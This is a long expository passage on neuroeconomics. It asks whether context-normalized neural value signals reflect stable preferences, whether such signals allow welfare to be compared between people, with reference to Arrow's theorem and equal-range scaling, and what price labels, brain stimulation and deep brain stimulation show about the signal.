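Past options are one source of uncertainty in a value reading. In Glimcher's version of the formula, σ tracks the typical value of the options someone has recently seen. If a run of good snacks raises σ from 10 to 40, an item worth 20, seen alone, gives a reading of 33.3, the same reading an item worth 5 gave when σ was 10.

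Glimcher describes an experiment that tested for this effect. Hungry volunteers said how much they would pay for each of 30 snacks. They then bid for 300 rounds on only the ten or so snacks they valued most, or only those they valued least. When all 30 snacks came back, people bid less than before if they had been bidding on the snacks they valued most, and about 10% more if they had been bidding on those they valued least. The difference faded over about 45 rounds. A researcher who scanned someone just after lunch at an expensive restaurant would not have a record of her earlier options, as the experimenters did.

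The brain can also switch scales from one moment to the next. In *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, Cross, Webb and O'Doherty (2025) scanned 14 people on three days each while they chose between money and either a single item or a pair of items. Single items and pairs appeared in random order, so the brain had no time to adapt gradually. Activity in the vmPFC followed how good an offer was compared with others of its type, rather than its value in dollars.

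On average, people bid $3.34 for a single food and $5.96 for a pair. If someone would pay $4 for a particular single food and $4 for a particular pair, the food is better than the average single food and the pair is worse than the average pair. On Cross and colleagues' account, the single food should therefore produce the higher reading, although she would pay the same for both. They also tested whether the activity instead reflected the difference between an offer and the money available, but that difference explained the activity less well.

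These results complicate Wu and Glimcher's account, in which the brain's valuation areas respond to each option regardless of what else is available and other areas then compare the options. Part of the evidence for this is that an orbitofrontal neuron's response to one juice doesn't depend on which other juice the monkey could have. But the same neuron adapts to the range of values that its own juice takes over a session, so its response still depends on context.

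Expectations are harder to observe than past options. Glimcher treats σ partly as the brain's estimate of what is likely to come next, so two people who have seen the same snacks could give different readings if only one of them expects dessert. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) adds reference points and emotional states to these influences and concludes that high activity in the striatum does not directly measure welfare.

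Bodily state raises a different problem, because it can change the value itself. Barack describes orbitofrontal neurons that respond to a smell associated with a particular juice, but respond less after the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. The change is specific to the food or drink consumed. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, this specificity helps animals get a wide range of nutrients. The reading falls because the animal wants the juice less, so a correction that removed every effect of context would remove this information too. To correct only the rescaling, a researcher has to know how much of a change comes from the scale and how much from the person's wants.

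The neurons that carry the signal may also change. Elston and Wallis (2025), in *Context-dependent decision-making in the primate hippocampal–prefrontal circuit*, recorded from two monkeys in a task where the best choice depended on which of two states applied. Many orbitofrontal neurons carried value in one state but not in the other, so a reading calibrated in one state would rely partly on the wrong neurons in the other. *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* reports that the normalization itself changes with the kind of choice an animal faces, so a correction that works in one task may fail in another.

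Engineers who only need to predict choices can keep recalibrating their decoder, the program that translates neural activity into choices. *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications* (2025) proposes a decoder that keeps learning as the signals change, which could keep its predictions accurate. But it needs feedback on whether those predictions were right, so it can't be used as an independent check on the behaviour it learns from.

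### The price of a shock

An experiment on pain by Ivo Vlaev and colleagues gives a reason to doubt the worked example's assumption that each item has a fixed value and only the reading changes.

In an experiment described by Srivastava, Vul and Schrater in *Magnitude-sensitive preference formation*, Vlaev's team gave people either 40 or 80 pence and let them spend it, over many rounds, on avoiding electric shocks. There were three strengths of shock. Some people experienced the low and medium shocks, and others the medium and high ones.

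The price people paid to avoid a medium shock depended on how much money they had been given and on which other shock they had experienced. If avoiding the shock had a fixed value in money, they should have paid about the same throughout. A richer person might reasonably pay more for comfort, but an extra 40 pence barely changes most people's wealth.

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that people have no fixed inner measure of what a shock is worth, but the payments alone don't establish this. Few people have ever paid to avoid an electric shock, so they may have used the allowance as a hint about a reasonable price. Someone's dislike of the shock could then stay the same while her bids changed. Brain readings may not settle the question either because, for the reasons already given, a reading could shift with the other shocks even if her dislike did not.

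### Is there a stable value underneath?

Glimcher believes that the brain represents how much reward each option will bring on average, but that its limited precision distorts the representation. On this view, the resulting inconsistencies are a trade-off for efficiency. They follow rules, so a scientist who knew those rules could in principle correct for them. Glimcher also suggests that people could avoid some inconsistent choices by waiting until their brains had adapted to a new range of values.

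It is less clear what the correction would recover. Glimcher's examples of the underlying quantity are objective, such as calories or money. Recovering the number of calories in an apple would not tell us how much someone wanted it. To measure preference, the formula would need the person's own valuation as its input, and we can't observe that separately.

Srivastava and colleagues try to do without any such input. In their theory, people remember which option was best in past situations and judge an option by how often it was best in situations like the present one. Suppose a woman picked tea eight of the ten times she chose a drink at the office, and two of the ten times she chose one at a café. Tea then scores 0.8 if she is at the office, 0.2 if she is at the café, and 0.5 if she can't tell which, and the theory gives tea no other value for her.

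An early version of the theory treated a 10% chance of $20 and a 10% chance of $20,000 as equally good when the alternative was a sure $1, because it recorded only which option was better. Srivastava and colleagues fixed this flaw by adding people's experience of the numbers on money and prices. They assume that people see small sums more often than large ones and know that more money is better. From these assumptions, they derive a curve much like an ordinary utility curve for money, as well as several familiar patterns of demand.

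This is a real achievement for a theory without utilities, but it doesn't show that brains lack them, because two theories can predict the same choices through different mechanisms. To decide between Glimcher's theory and that of Srivastava and colleagues, we need cases where the two theories make different predictions.

### Evidence that could separate the two views

A stable value should stay the same when the neural scale changes. Rustichini and colleagues tested this with monkeys. Suppose a monkey can get up to two drops of juice A or up to five drops of juice B. Under range adaptation, one drop of A and two and a half drops of B each produce half the maximum response. If the experimenters now offer up to ten drops of B, it takes five drops to produce half the maximum. A monkey that simply compared the responses would start to demand twice as much B in exchange for a drop of A.

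In each of 220 sessions, the experimenters halved or doubled the range of one juice and compared how many drops of juice B the monkey treated as worth one drop of juice A before and after the change. If the monkeys' choices had followed the uncorrected responses, this rate would have changed by a factor of two. The ratio between the two rates averaged 1.006, which is indistinguishable from no change.

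Some later stage in the monkey's brain must therefore correct for the rescaling. Rustichini and colleagues suspect that the connections from the value neurons to the next stage adjust to compensate, but they have not yet tested this. If they are right, the monkey's preference is stable, but a scientist who read only the firing rates would still be misled.

Their result is the best evidence for a stable value, but it comes from two monkeys and juices they had tasted many times. Rustichini and colleagues suggest that it can be reconciled with context effects in people if the correction takes longer than the rescaling, because choices would then be distorted for a while after the context changes. This fits the snack bids, which recovered after about 45 rounds.

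However, context could also explain the recovery. Bids returned to their old level after the original set of 30 snacks returned, and that set is also a context. We would therefore expect the same result even if snacks had no stable values.

Experiments that mix options from different contexts are more informative, and so far they partly support both views. In Bavard and colleagues' experiment, people chose a 50-point symbol less often if they had learned about it alongside an 86-point symbol than if it had been the best in its group. The 50-point symbols were all worth the same, so people had not simply stored each symbol's value in points. But they also chose the 86-point symbols more often than the 50-point symbols that had been best in their groups, which they would have had no reason to do if they had remembered only each symbol's place in its group.

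*Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* raises the possibility that such results have little to do with value. People who repeatedly pick the best symbol in a group may keep picking it out of habit. They would then be less likely to pick a 50-point symbol that had appeared beside a better one, because they had rarely chosen it before. Habit probably doesn't explain the results completely, since Bavard and colleagues also asked people to rate the symbols and the ratings agreed closely with their choices. Still, people may rate a symbol highly because they remember choosing it.

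Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos (2025), in *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative*, avoided part of this problem by asking people for values before they had made any choices. In two experiments, a total of 98 people learned the worth of three coloured coins by seeing clouds of dots. The best coin was worth 50 or 55 dots, the next was worth five fewer, and the third was worth either 18 or 40.

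When the third coin was worth 40, people gave lower estimates for both of the better coins. The effect came from what they had seen while learning. When they later chose between the two better coins, their preference was the same whether or not the third was available. This counts against a formula that rescales values only by the options available at the moment of choice, at least for this kind of task.

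Neither kind of normalization explained the results well. When the third coin was better, people's estimates for the other two coins fell, and for many people the gap between those two estimates grew. Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos tested a form of range adaptation that divides each value by the range without first subtracting the lowest value. A better third coin narrows the range, so this form wrongly predicts higher values for the other two. The form given earlier, which subtracts the lowest value, predicts a fall for the second coin but no change for the best one. Divisive normalization correctly predicts that both fall, but it also predicts that the gap between them shrinks.

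A model that builds values out of comparisons did better. It counts how often each coin wins when people compare it with another from memory. Suppose someone makes 100 comparisons for each pair:

| | Third coin worth 18 | Third coin worth 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Best coin's wins | 70 + 100 = 170 | 70 + 95 = 165 |
| Second coin's wins | 30 + 100 = 130 | 30 + 85 = 115 |
| Gap | 40 | 50 |

Both coins lose some of their wins to a better third coin, and the gap between them grows because the second coin loses more. The gap can also shrink if she seldom compares the second coin with the third. The model can therefore cover both kinds of people, and it was the best model for 53% of volunteers in the first experiment and 65% in the second.

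The success of this model favours Srivastava and colleagues, because in the model a coin's value is only a record of wins against other coins. But the model bases those comparisons on noisy memories of the actual numbers of dots. People's estimates were also very accurate, with an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the true numbers, so they had retained a good deal of information about the coins themselves. Retaining such information may be easier for dots, which anyone can count, than for the pleasure of a snack.

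The answer may also be a matter of degree. *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data*, from 2026, gives each outcome a value of

(1 − w) × place in the range of the whole experiment + w × place in the range of the current round

Suppose an option pays 30 in an experiment where payoffs run from 0 to 100, and payoffs in the current round run from 10 to 30. The option's position is 0.3 in the experiment's range and 1 in the round's range, so its value is 0.65 when w = 0.5. If w were 0, the current round would not affect the value, but the experiment's best and worst payoffs still would, so the value would be stable only within that experiment.

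A stricter test would estimate K, σ and one value for each item from brain readings in some contexts, then use those estimates to predict readings and choices in others. In the worked example, the item worth 20 should give a reading of 33.3 beside an item worth 30. If the reading were 45 instead, the item would have to be worth about 33 in this context to fit the formula. A few such failures could mean that the formula was wrong. If the item needed a new value in every context no matter which formula was used, there would be little reason to think it had a stable value.

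For this to be a fair test, researchers would have to choose the formula beforehand, because it has so many adjustable parts that it could fit almost any set of readings after the fact. Glimcher's full version raises values to a power, gives each option its own weight and lets σ drift. Glimcher accepts that the basic formula can't explain cases where context clearly reverses a preference, and suggests adding a second stage or rescaling each feature of an option separately.

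The pain experiment could also provide a test. Researchers could let people buy relief from medium and high shocks for hundreds of rounds, then replace the high shocks with low ones and keep going. If the price of avoiding a medium shock jumped and then drifted back while the new shocks continued, a stable value with a slow correction would explain this well. If the price settled at a new level instead, it would be hard to say which of the two prices was the true one.

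## Can neural value be compared between people?

Even if neuroscientists could find one stable value for each option for each person, a government choosing between a park and a bus line would still have to weigh one resident's gain against another's loss. If Ann would be 6 units better off with the park and Ben 4 units better off with the bus line, the park is the better choice only if Ann's units are more than two-thirds the size of Ben's. Jeremy Bentham, whose theory depends on adding up different people's gains and losses, saw the difficulty and remarked that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears" (quoted in Binmore, 2009, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*).

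Choices don't reveal the size of the units. Even von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale lets us multiply all of Ann's utilities by any positive number. Her gain from the park could equally be 0.6 or 60. She would make the same choices either way, but at 0.6 the bus line wins.

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that adding people's utilities is nevertheless right under some assumptions. If each person's ranking of gambles and the overall ranking obey the rules of expected utility, and the overall ranking respects unanimous preferences, then the overall ranking must follow a sum of individual utilities. But as Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, this holds only if we choose a suitable scale for each person. The theorem supports adding Ann's utility to Ben's without establishing how many units of hers equal one of his.

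The comparison a government needs depends on its aims. Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, notes that utilitarians must compare the sizes of people's gains and losses, while those who give priority to the worst off must also compare how well off people are.

### Arrow's theorem and firing rates

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that groups are limited in how they can combine their members' preferences if they can't compare value between people. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are choosing between a park, a bus line and a library. Ann ranks them in that order. Ben prefers the bus line, then the library, then the park, and Cara prefers the library, then the park, then the bus line. By two votes to one, they prefer the park to the bus line, the bus line to the library, and the library to the park, so voting on pairs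 gives no overall winner.

Arrow proved that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, never a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
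- How the group ranks two options depends only on how its members rank those two.

Arrow allowed only rankings as inputs because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

In *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2011), thought neuroscience could help solve a problem with coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. He expected that people would still disagree at that point, so the AI would need a way to combine their preferences. He took Arrow's theorem to rule out a reasonable method only if preferences are mere rankings. He wrote that neuroscientists had found that the brain encodes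 preferences cardinally, with action potentials (spikes) per second as a natural unit. One commenter traced this claim to Glimcher's theory that firing rates carry utility.

Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that economists already had cardinal utilities from von Neumann and Morgenstern but lacked a way to combine them across people. Each person's utilities can be rescaled without changing their preferences. Even if a brain used one particular scale internally, Dai thought it would be "morally indefensible" to base how much the person counts on that scale. Muehlhauser answered that he didn't know how to solve this problem, and that it went beyond a post about Arrow's theorem.

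In fact the theorem raises the same problem. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, sets out which kinds of information would allow a method to meet Arrow's conditions:

| What we know | Is there a method that meets the conditions? |
|---|---|
| Each person's ranking | No |
| Each person's cardinal utilities | No |
| Each person's ranking, and who is better off than whom | Yes |
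| Each person's cardinal utilities, and whose gains are larger | Yes |
| Each person's utilities measured from a meaningful zero, in unknown units | Yes |

Cardinal utilities are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary. The last row partly supports Muehlhauser, though, because firing rates have a true zero. If all utilities are positive, a group can rank options by multiplying its members' utilities together. Suppose the park is worth 8 to Ann and 3 to Ben, and the bus line is worth 4 to Ann and 5 to Ben. The park wins by 24 to 20. If Ben's numbers were ten times larger, it would still win, by 240 to 200. If the group added utilities instead, rescaling Ben's numbers could change the result. The park wins by 11 to 9 with the original numbers but loses by 54 to 38 with the larger ones.

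Multiplying works only if zero marks the same thing in everyone, such as the line between a good experience and a bad one. Zero spikes per second doesn't mark that line. Many neurons fire even at rest, and some value neurons fire less as value rises, so those neurons could be silent during a very good experience. A utilitarian also can't use multiplication to find out whose gain is larger.

### Do spikes provide a shared unit?

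Suppose Ann and Ben have value neurons with the same maximum rate, 100 spikes per second. They eat the same chocolate, and in both of them the neurons fire at 80. Perhaps they enjoy it equally. Or perhaps Ann's feelings are twice as strong for the same firing:

Ann's pleasure = 0.2 × 80 = 16

Ben's pleasure = 0.1 × 80 = 8

Both possibilities fit the recordings and every choice Ann and Ben make. If Ann's feelings are all twice as strong, her choices stay the same, because she weighs chocolate only against other things she feels. List quotes the economist Jevons, who argued similarly that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another without anyone being able to tell. The shared maximum doesn't help distinguish the possibilities, because it describes how fast the neurons can fire, not how much anyone feels when they do.

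To compare Ann with Ben, we have to assume that the same rule turns utility into firing in both of them:

reading = f(utility), with the same f for everyone

List gives neural activity, facial expressions and heart rate as examples of readings to which this could apply. The evidence cannot establish the assumption, because we cannot measure Ann's utility independently. Even if the assumption is true, we may know only that f rises with utility. We could then tell from readings of 80 and 40 who is better off, but not by how much. To compare gains, we would need a signal that follows gains in the same way in everyone, as well as each person's choices between gambles.

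Harsanyi thought scientists should make such an assumption whenever two people are alike in every relevant observable way, because it would be gratuitous to suppose a hidden difference between them. A sceptic can answer, in the philosopher Donald Davidson's words, that there is "no scientific reason to postulate anything at all". List prefers Harsanyi's approach and compares it to interpreting speech. When someone points at a rabbit and calls it a rabbit, we assume she means what we would mean, though her behaviour also fits stranger meanings, such as "undetached rabbit part". We can assume this without proof as long as we have no evidence against it.

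This is a sensible way to treat two people who seem alike, but it is less useful when their brains differ. Suppose Ann has a million value neurons, each firing at 80 out of a possible 100 spikes per second, and Ben has two million, each firing at 45 out of a possible 50. Ann has the higher rate per neuron (80 to 45), but Ben has more total spikes per second (90 million to 80 million) and is closer to his maximum (90% to 80%). We can't tell which of these comparisons to use just by measuring in spikes per second.

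### Defending a physiological basis

Sevilla, a researcher in global health at Harvard, argues that brain states can be a basis for comparing people. On this view, every type of mental state corresponds to a type of brain state, so two people in identical brain states must feel the same. Any difference in the strength of a feeling must also correspond to some difference in the brain. If Ann enjoys chocolate twice as much as Ben does, her brain must differ from his in some way that scientists could in principle find.

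This is a good reply to Jevons, but it doesn't support using firing rates in particular. The difference between Ann and Ben could lie in how the rest of the brain responds to the value neurons, even if those neurons fire at the same rate in both people.

Sevilla also attaches three conditions to the proposal. The correspondence between mind and brain has to be lawlike. Neuroscience has to make far more progress, which may take centuries. And to learn which brain states go with which feelings, researchers have to trust what people do and say in carefully controlled settings. This last condition brings back the problem of comparing feelings between people. Sevilla mentions research in which a certain brain wave lasted longer when people felt more pain. If Ann and Ben both rate their pain at 7 out of 10, and their waves last equally long, we can conclude that they are in equal pain only if a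 7 means the same to both.

Even a perfect comparison of two people's pain would leave out most of their welfare. People also have feelings about their work, their friends and their past. Sevilla thinks it would be convenient if one overall attitude summed these up, but leaves open whether there is one. If there isn't, scientists might be able to show that Ann is in less pain than Ben but lonelier, without being able to show who is better off.

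The economist Yew-Kwang Ng is more optimistic that such comparisons are possible in principle. In *Welfare Economics*, Ng (2004) imagines that in several hundred or a thousand years neurologists might measure happiness with a "eudaimonometer". He concludes that the sum of everyone's happiness is an objective quantity even though we can't measure it yet. By List's distinction between evidence and fact, Ann may in fact enjoy chocolate more than Ben does even if no evidence could show it. Ng could therefore be right even though no such meter exists, but imagining one doesn't show that there is a fact for it to measure.

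### Giving everyone the same range

An older proposal avoids feelings altogether. It gives each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best option a utility of 1, and places everything else in between:

scaled utility = (u − u_worst) / (u_best − u_worst)

If each person's utilities are rescaled to run from zero for their least preferred option to one for their most preferred, multiplying all of one person's original utilities by ten doesn't change the result. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended this scaling for utility understood as the satisfaction of preferences, since two people who both get what they most prefer have their preferences equally satisfied. But he denied that this kind of utility is what utilitarian economists need.

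The rule has one clear advantage over raw firing rates. Because everyone has an equal range, nobody's preferences can count for more than anyone else's across the whole range. This prevents two problems. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post imagined people altering their own brains to make all their utilities a hundred times larger, which would leave their choices the same but give them far more influence over any decision based on the total. Another commenter raised utility monsters, beings who get so much more from everything than other people do that a utilitarian would give them nearly all of it.

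The main objection to putting everyone's values on the same 0-to-1 scale is that it hides how much more one person may have at stake than another. Suppose Ann and Ben are choosing between a peanut stew and a lentil curry. Ann slightly prefers the stew, and Ben is dangerously allergic to peanuts. If these are the only options, each person's favourite gets a 1 and the other dish gets a 0, so the dishes tie. Widening the range to include every life they could lead would help, but the comparison would then depend on extremes that neither of them will ever face.

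Sevilla objects that the rule can't take account of how people feel. If John is depressed even when he has his best option, while someone else is happy with hers, the rule still counts them as equally well off. Its defenders can't reply that John's best option would surely make him happy, because the rule was meant to compare people without knowing anything about their feelings.

List suggests fixing the scale with two standard conditions instead, one of deprivation and one of plenty, and treating the move from deprivation to plenty as an equal gain for everyone. Suppose Ann is indifferent between a small flat and a gamble with a 60% chance of plenty and a 40% chance of deprivation. On a scale from 0 for deprivation to 1 for plenty, the flat is then worth 0.6 to her, and a government can compare this with another person's figure. The method needs no brain data, but List acknowledges that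 treating the gain as equal for everyone is a moral decision.

### Rich and deprived lives

Context normalization in the brain can, on its own, rescale value signals in roughly the way the equal-range rule rescales utilities. The formula for range adaptation is the formula for scaled utility multiplied by the neuron's maximum firing rate.

Suppose for the moment that we knew what everything was worth to two women on a shared scale, and that their neurons fired at up to 100 spikes per second:

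| | Worst recent option | Middling option | Best recent option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprived woman: actual value | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Deprived woman: reading | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Rich woman: actual value | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Rich woman: reading | 0 | 50 | 100 |

The two women's readings are identical, although the rich woman's worst option is worth five times as much to her as the deprived woman's best option is to her. A government that relied on the readings would conclude that the women are equally well off.

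Small gains have the opposite problem, in that the scanner would show a large difference between two equal gains. One extra unit of value raises the deprived woman's reading by 10 and the rich woman's by 2.

This makes it hard to interpret the most direct attempt at such comparisons so far. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) funds a project to develop brain measures of happiness that are comparable between people, and cites Arrow's theorem as a reason for it. JST's *Maximizing well-being and agency on the basis of interpersonal comparison* (2023) says, as an example, that people expect 10,000 yen to please a poor person more than a rich one, though no scientific method could check this.

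Kaosu Matsumori, one of the project's researchers, had already tried to do so. In KAKEN's *2021 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report*, Matsumori reports a larger signal change per yen in the vmPFC and anterior cingulate cortex of people with lower household incomes. In a separate experiment, impartial observers judged that a yen gave people in the poorer half of the sample about twice as much utility as those in the richer half. The scans and the observers' judgements agreed statistically. Matsumori then planned to measure the utilities of about 60 people and divide their payments accordingly.

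The project has since used scans of several thousand people. JST's *Maximizing well-being and agency on the basis of interpersonal comparison* (2025) again reports that poorer people have stronger brain responses to receiving money, but also that they desire money less. It says this shows that happiness from money can be compared between people, and that it challenges the assumption in cost-benefit analysis that a yen is worth the same to everyone.

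That assumption may well be wrong, but these scans alone cannot show that. A yen may please poorer people more, or their neurons may have adapted to smaller sums, as in the table. The observers' judgements don't settle the matter either, because the observers could not feel anyone else's pleasure. They may have shared the common belief that money matters more to the poor. *Neural reward representations enable utilitarian welfare maximization* reports that people can put others' preferences on a common scale, and that vmPFC activity reflects that scale. But the scale is in the observer's brain, and another observer may use a different one.

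Brain readings can also depend on what other people get. In *Social comparison affects reward-related brain activity in the human ventral striatum* (2007), researchers scanned people in pairs while both earned money for correct answers. Each person's response to a payment depended partly on what the other received. Researchers at Caltech and Trinity College Dublin found that reward areas respond more strongly when a poor person receives money than when a rich person does, even in the rich person's brain. Adding up everyone's readings would therefore count some of the poor person's gain twice, once in each brain. A utilitarian may want to include the rich person's pleasure at someone else's good luck, but that pleasure doesn't show what money is worth to the rich person.

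Other studies have had conflicting results on how wealth affects the signal. Decker, Meisler and colleagues (2024) scanned more than 100 adolescents while they guessed whether a number would be above or below 5. The striatum responded much more to correct guesses in adolescents from better-off families. However, *Subcortical structural variations associated with low socioeconomic status in adolescents* cites an earlier study by Gonzalez, Allen and Coan in which people from worse neighbourhoods had stronger responses to reward.

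Taken at face value, Decker and colleagues' result would mean that a prize does more for a well-off teenager than for a poor one, and a government that wanted the highest total reading would give its money to the well-off. Neuroscience News' *Wealth Shapes Brain's Reward Response* reports a different explanation, that the brain dampens its response to rewards where they are scarce. This is plausible, although simple range adaptation would predict a stronger response in poorer teenagers. But if adaptation can explain why poorer teenagers respond less, researchers also have to rule it out before taking stronger responses in poorer adults as evidence of greater pleasure.

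## What follows if the signal can be steered?

A person's surroundings can shift a value signal without anyone intending it, and sellers, doctors and experimenters can change it deliberately with price labels, drugs or electric current. If changing the signal also changes what someone chooses, the signal is probably part of how she chooses rather than a by-product. But if other people can raise it while the rest of her life stays the same, a higher reading is poor evidence that she is better off.

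### The price on the bottle

In 2008 Hilke Plassmann, Baba Shiv and two colleagues pumped small amounts of wine into people's mouths while scanning their brains. As Stanford News' *Price tag can change the way people experience wine, study shows* (2008) explains, the tasters thought they were trying five Cabernet Sauvignons, but there were only three:

| Real price | Price the tasters saw |
|---|---|
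| $5 | $5 or $45 |
| $35 | $35 |
| $90 | $90 or $10 |

The tasters said they could taste five different wines. When the same wine had a higher price, they liked it more and activity in their medial orbitofrontal cortex was higher. When they tasted the wines without prices, their ratings were unrelated to what the wines cost.

Tasters might say they like a $45 wine because they think they should, but the higher price didn't raise all their ratings. It had no effect on how intense they found the wine. The scans are further evidence that the enjoyment was real, but they aren't conclusive, because the same region also responds to rewards people only expect. In Caltech's *Wine study shows price influences perception*, Rangel, one of the researchers, argues that it makes sense for the brain to use the price. A sip gives only rough evidence of how good a wine is, and more expensive wines are usually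 better, so combining taste and price should improve the estimate.

Later experiments conflict on whether a high price adds pleasure or a low price reduces it. In *How context alters value* (2017), Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues repeated the scanning experiment with 30 people and compared their ratings with those from a blind tasting a week later. The average rating was 4.19 with a €3 label, 5.03 with no label and 5.21 with an €18 label. So most of the difference came from the low price making the wine less pleasant.

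Schmidt and colleagues also tested whether brain activity could explain the effect. Higher price labels were associated with more activity in the vmPFC and the ventral striatum, and more activity was associated with higher ratings. Controlling for this activity weakened the link between label and rating but didn't remove it. This is consistent with the activity carrying part of the effect, but the label could also have changed the activity and the rating separately.

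Werner, Birkhaeuer and colleagues (2021), in *Price information influences the subjective experience of wine*, took the experiment out of the scanner. At a public event at the University of Basel, 140 people tasted wines from ordinary glasses and rated how pleasant they were from 1 to 6:

| Real price | No label | True label | False label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 francs | 2.53 | 2.53 | 3.04 (40 francs) |
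| 65 francs | 2.36 | 2.60 | 2.36 (16 francs) |

The false high price made the cheap wine more pleasant, while the false low price had no significant effect on the expensive one. This is the reverse of what Schmidt and colleagues found. In *When does the price affect the taste?*, Almenberg and Dreber (2011) also found that a low price didn't lower ratings, and that a high price shown before tasting raised them, though only among women. Werner and colleagues didn't correct for the number of tests they ran, so their result needs repeating. Price labels can clearly change how much people say they enjoy a wine, but it is uncertain which labels do so and for whom.

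### Stimulating the neurons

A label works through what a person reads and believes, so it can change her choice by a route other than the value signal. Stimulating the brain with electrodes is a more direct test. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a lever that sent a small current into their brains. When the electrodes were in certain places, the rats pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour, although doing so brought them no food or water.

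This showed that brain activity can drive behaviour without any outside reward. The rats may not have felt pleasure, though, since Berridge's experiments suggest that an animal can work hard for something without liking it more.

The lever experiment also left open whether value neurons affect choices between ordinary goods. Ballesta, Shi and their colleagues tested this in 2020 by stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex of two monkeys as they chose between drinks such as grape juice and peppermint tea. Bhandari (2020), in *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices*, explains that a low current made the neurons for both drinks fire faster. This might seem to leave the choice unchanged. But because of range adaptation, an extra spike represents more value for a drink with a wider range:

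added value = added firing × range of values / top firing rate

Suppose the neurons for both drinks have a top rate of 20 spikes per second, and the current adds 2. If the offers of grape juice range in value from 0 to 4 for the monkey, the current raises the juice's apparent value by 0.4. If the offers of tea range from 0 to 10, it raises the tea's apparent value by 1. A monkey that was indifferent between the two should now choose the tea.

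The monkeys' choices shifted towards the drink with the wider range. In 33 pairs of sessions, the researchers changed the amounts on offer while keeping the same two drinks and electrode position, and the bias typically changed as the formula predicts. This is much better evidence than a change in choices alone, because it is hard to see why a general disturbance would follow the formula.

When the monkeys saw the drinks one after the other, a stronger current during one offer instead made them more likely to choose the other drink. Bhandari takes this to mean that values computed in the region are necessary for choosing. However, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa point out in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022) that a strong current can also affect nearby fibres that connect other parts of the brain. They therefore tried a current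 of only 5 to 15 microamps, compared with up to 125 before. During the second offer, when the monkey could first compare the drinks, this weak current made its choices more erratic but didn't change how much of one drink the monkey would accept in place of the other, on average. Stimulation can therefore change a particular choice without changing the values behind it.

The evidence from rodents is mixed. Gardner and colleagues had also switched off the lateral orbitofrontal cortex in rats without changing their choices. But in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, switching off the lateral orbital area made the animals' choices much more variable, and they fell back on habits such as licking on the same side each time. The case for a causal role is therefore strongest for monkeys choosing between drinks. Padoa-Schioppa thinks the same circuit probably helps people choose careers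 and spouses, but nobody has tested that by stimulating the circuit in people.

The current made the monkeys choose the tea more often, which suggests that the signal helps cause choices. But the tea was no better for them than before, which makes the signal seem less reliable as a measure of how well off they were.

### Patients whose wants changed

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brain to treat Parkinson's disease and, less often, severe psychiatric disorders. This treatment, deep brain stimulation, can change what patients want. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr. B., who had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. Stimulation of his nucleus accumbens reduced his symptoms from extremely severe to mild within six months. He felt calm and confident, and began calling himself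 "Mr. B. II".

Mr. B. had never cared much about music, though he had liked the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch-language songs for decades. About six months after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs, and for years he listened to almost nothing else. But whenever the stimulator's battery ran down, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites.

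Because Mr. B.'s taste changed back each time, the stimulation was very probably the cause, but it is less clear how it worked. Mantione and colleagues suggest that the nucleus accumbens might encode musical preference, but also that Mr. B.'s new confidence might have drawn him to Cash, whose songs he said made him feel like the hero of a film. If confidence was the reason, the stimulation affected his taste mainly by changing how he felt about himself, and he then happened to hear Cash on the radio.

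Drugs can have similar effects. Some people who take dopamine agonists (drugs that mimic dopamine) for Parkinson's disease develop strong urges to gamble, shop or eat, which usually fade when doctors lower the dose. Someone might gamble every day on the drug and regret it afterwards, which makes it hard to tell whether the gambling reflected what they wanted. Addictive drugs raise the same difficulty.

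Doctors can also turn a patient's mood up and down. Nautilus' *Can you overdose on happiness* describes a man who already had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens when he came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery. The neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked the man about his well-being at each one. At 5 volts the man felt "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose sharply. They settled on 3 volts, where his happiness and anxiety were both about normal. The next day he came back to ask for a higher setting. Synofzik thought that making people happy wasn't a neurologist's job.

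### Is the drinker better off?

A thermometer's reading rises if you warm the room, but also if you hold a match to the bulb. Stimulating a monkey's value neurons with an electrode is like holding the match, because it changes the signal directly. Putting a higher price on a wine's label may be more like warming the room. If the wine really becomes more pleasant to drink, the higher signal is correct as a measure of experienced utility, which leaves the question of whether the extra pleasure makes the drinker's life go better.

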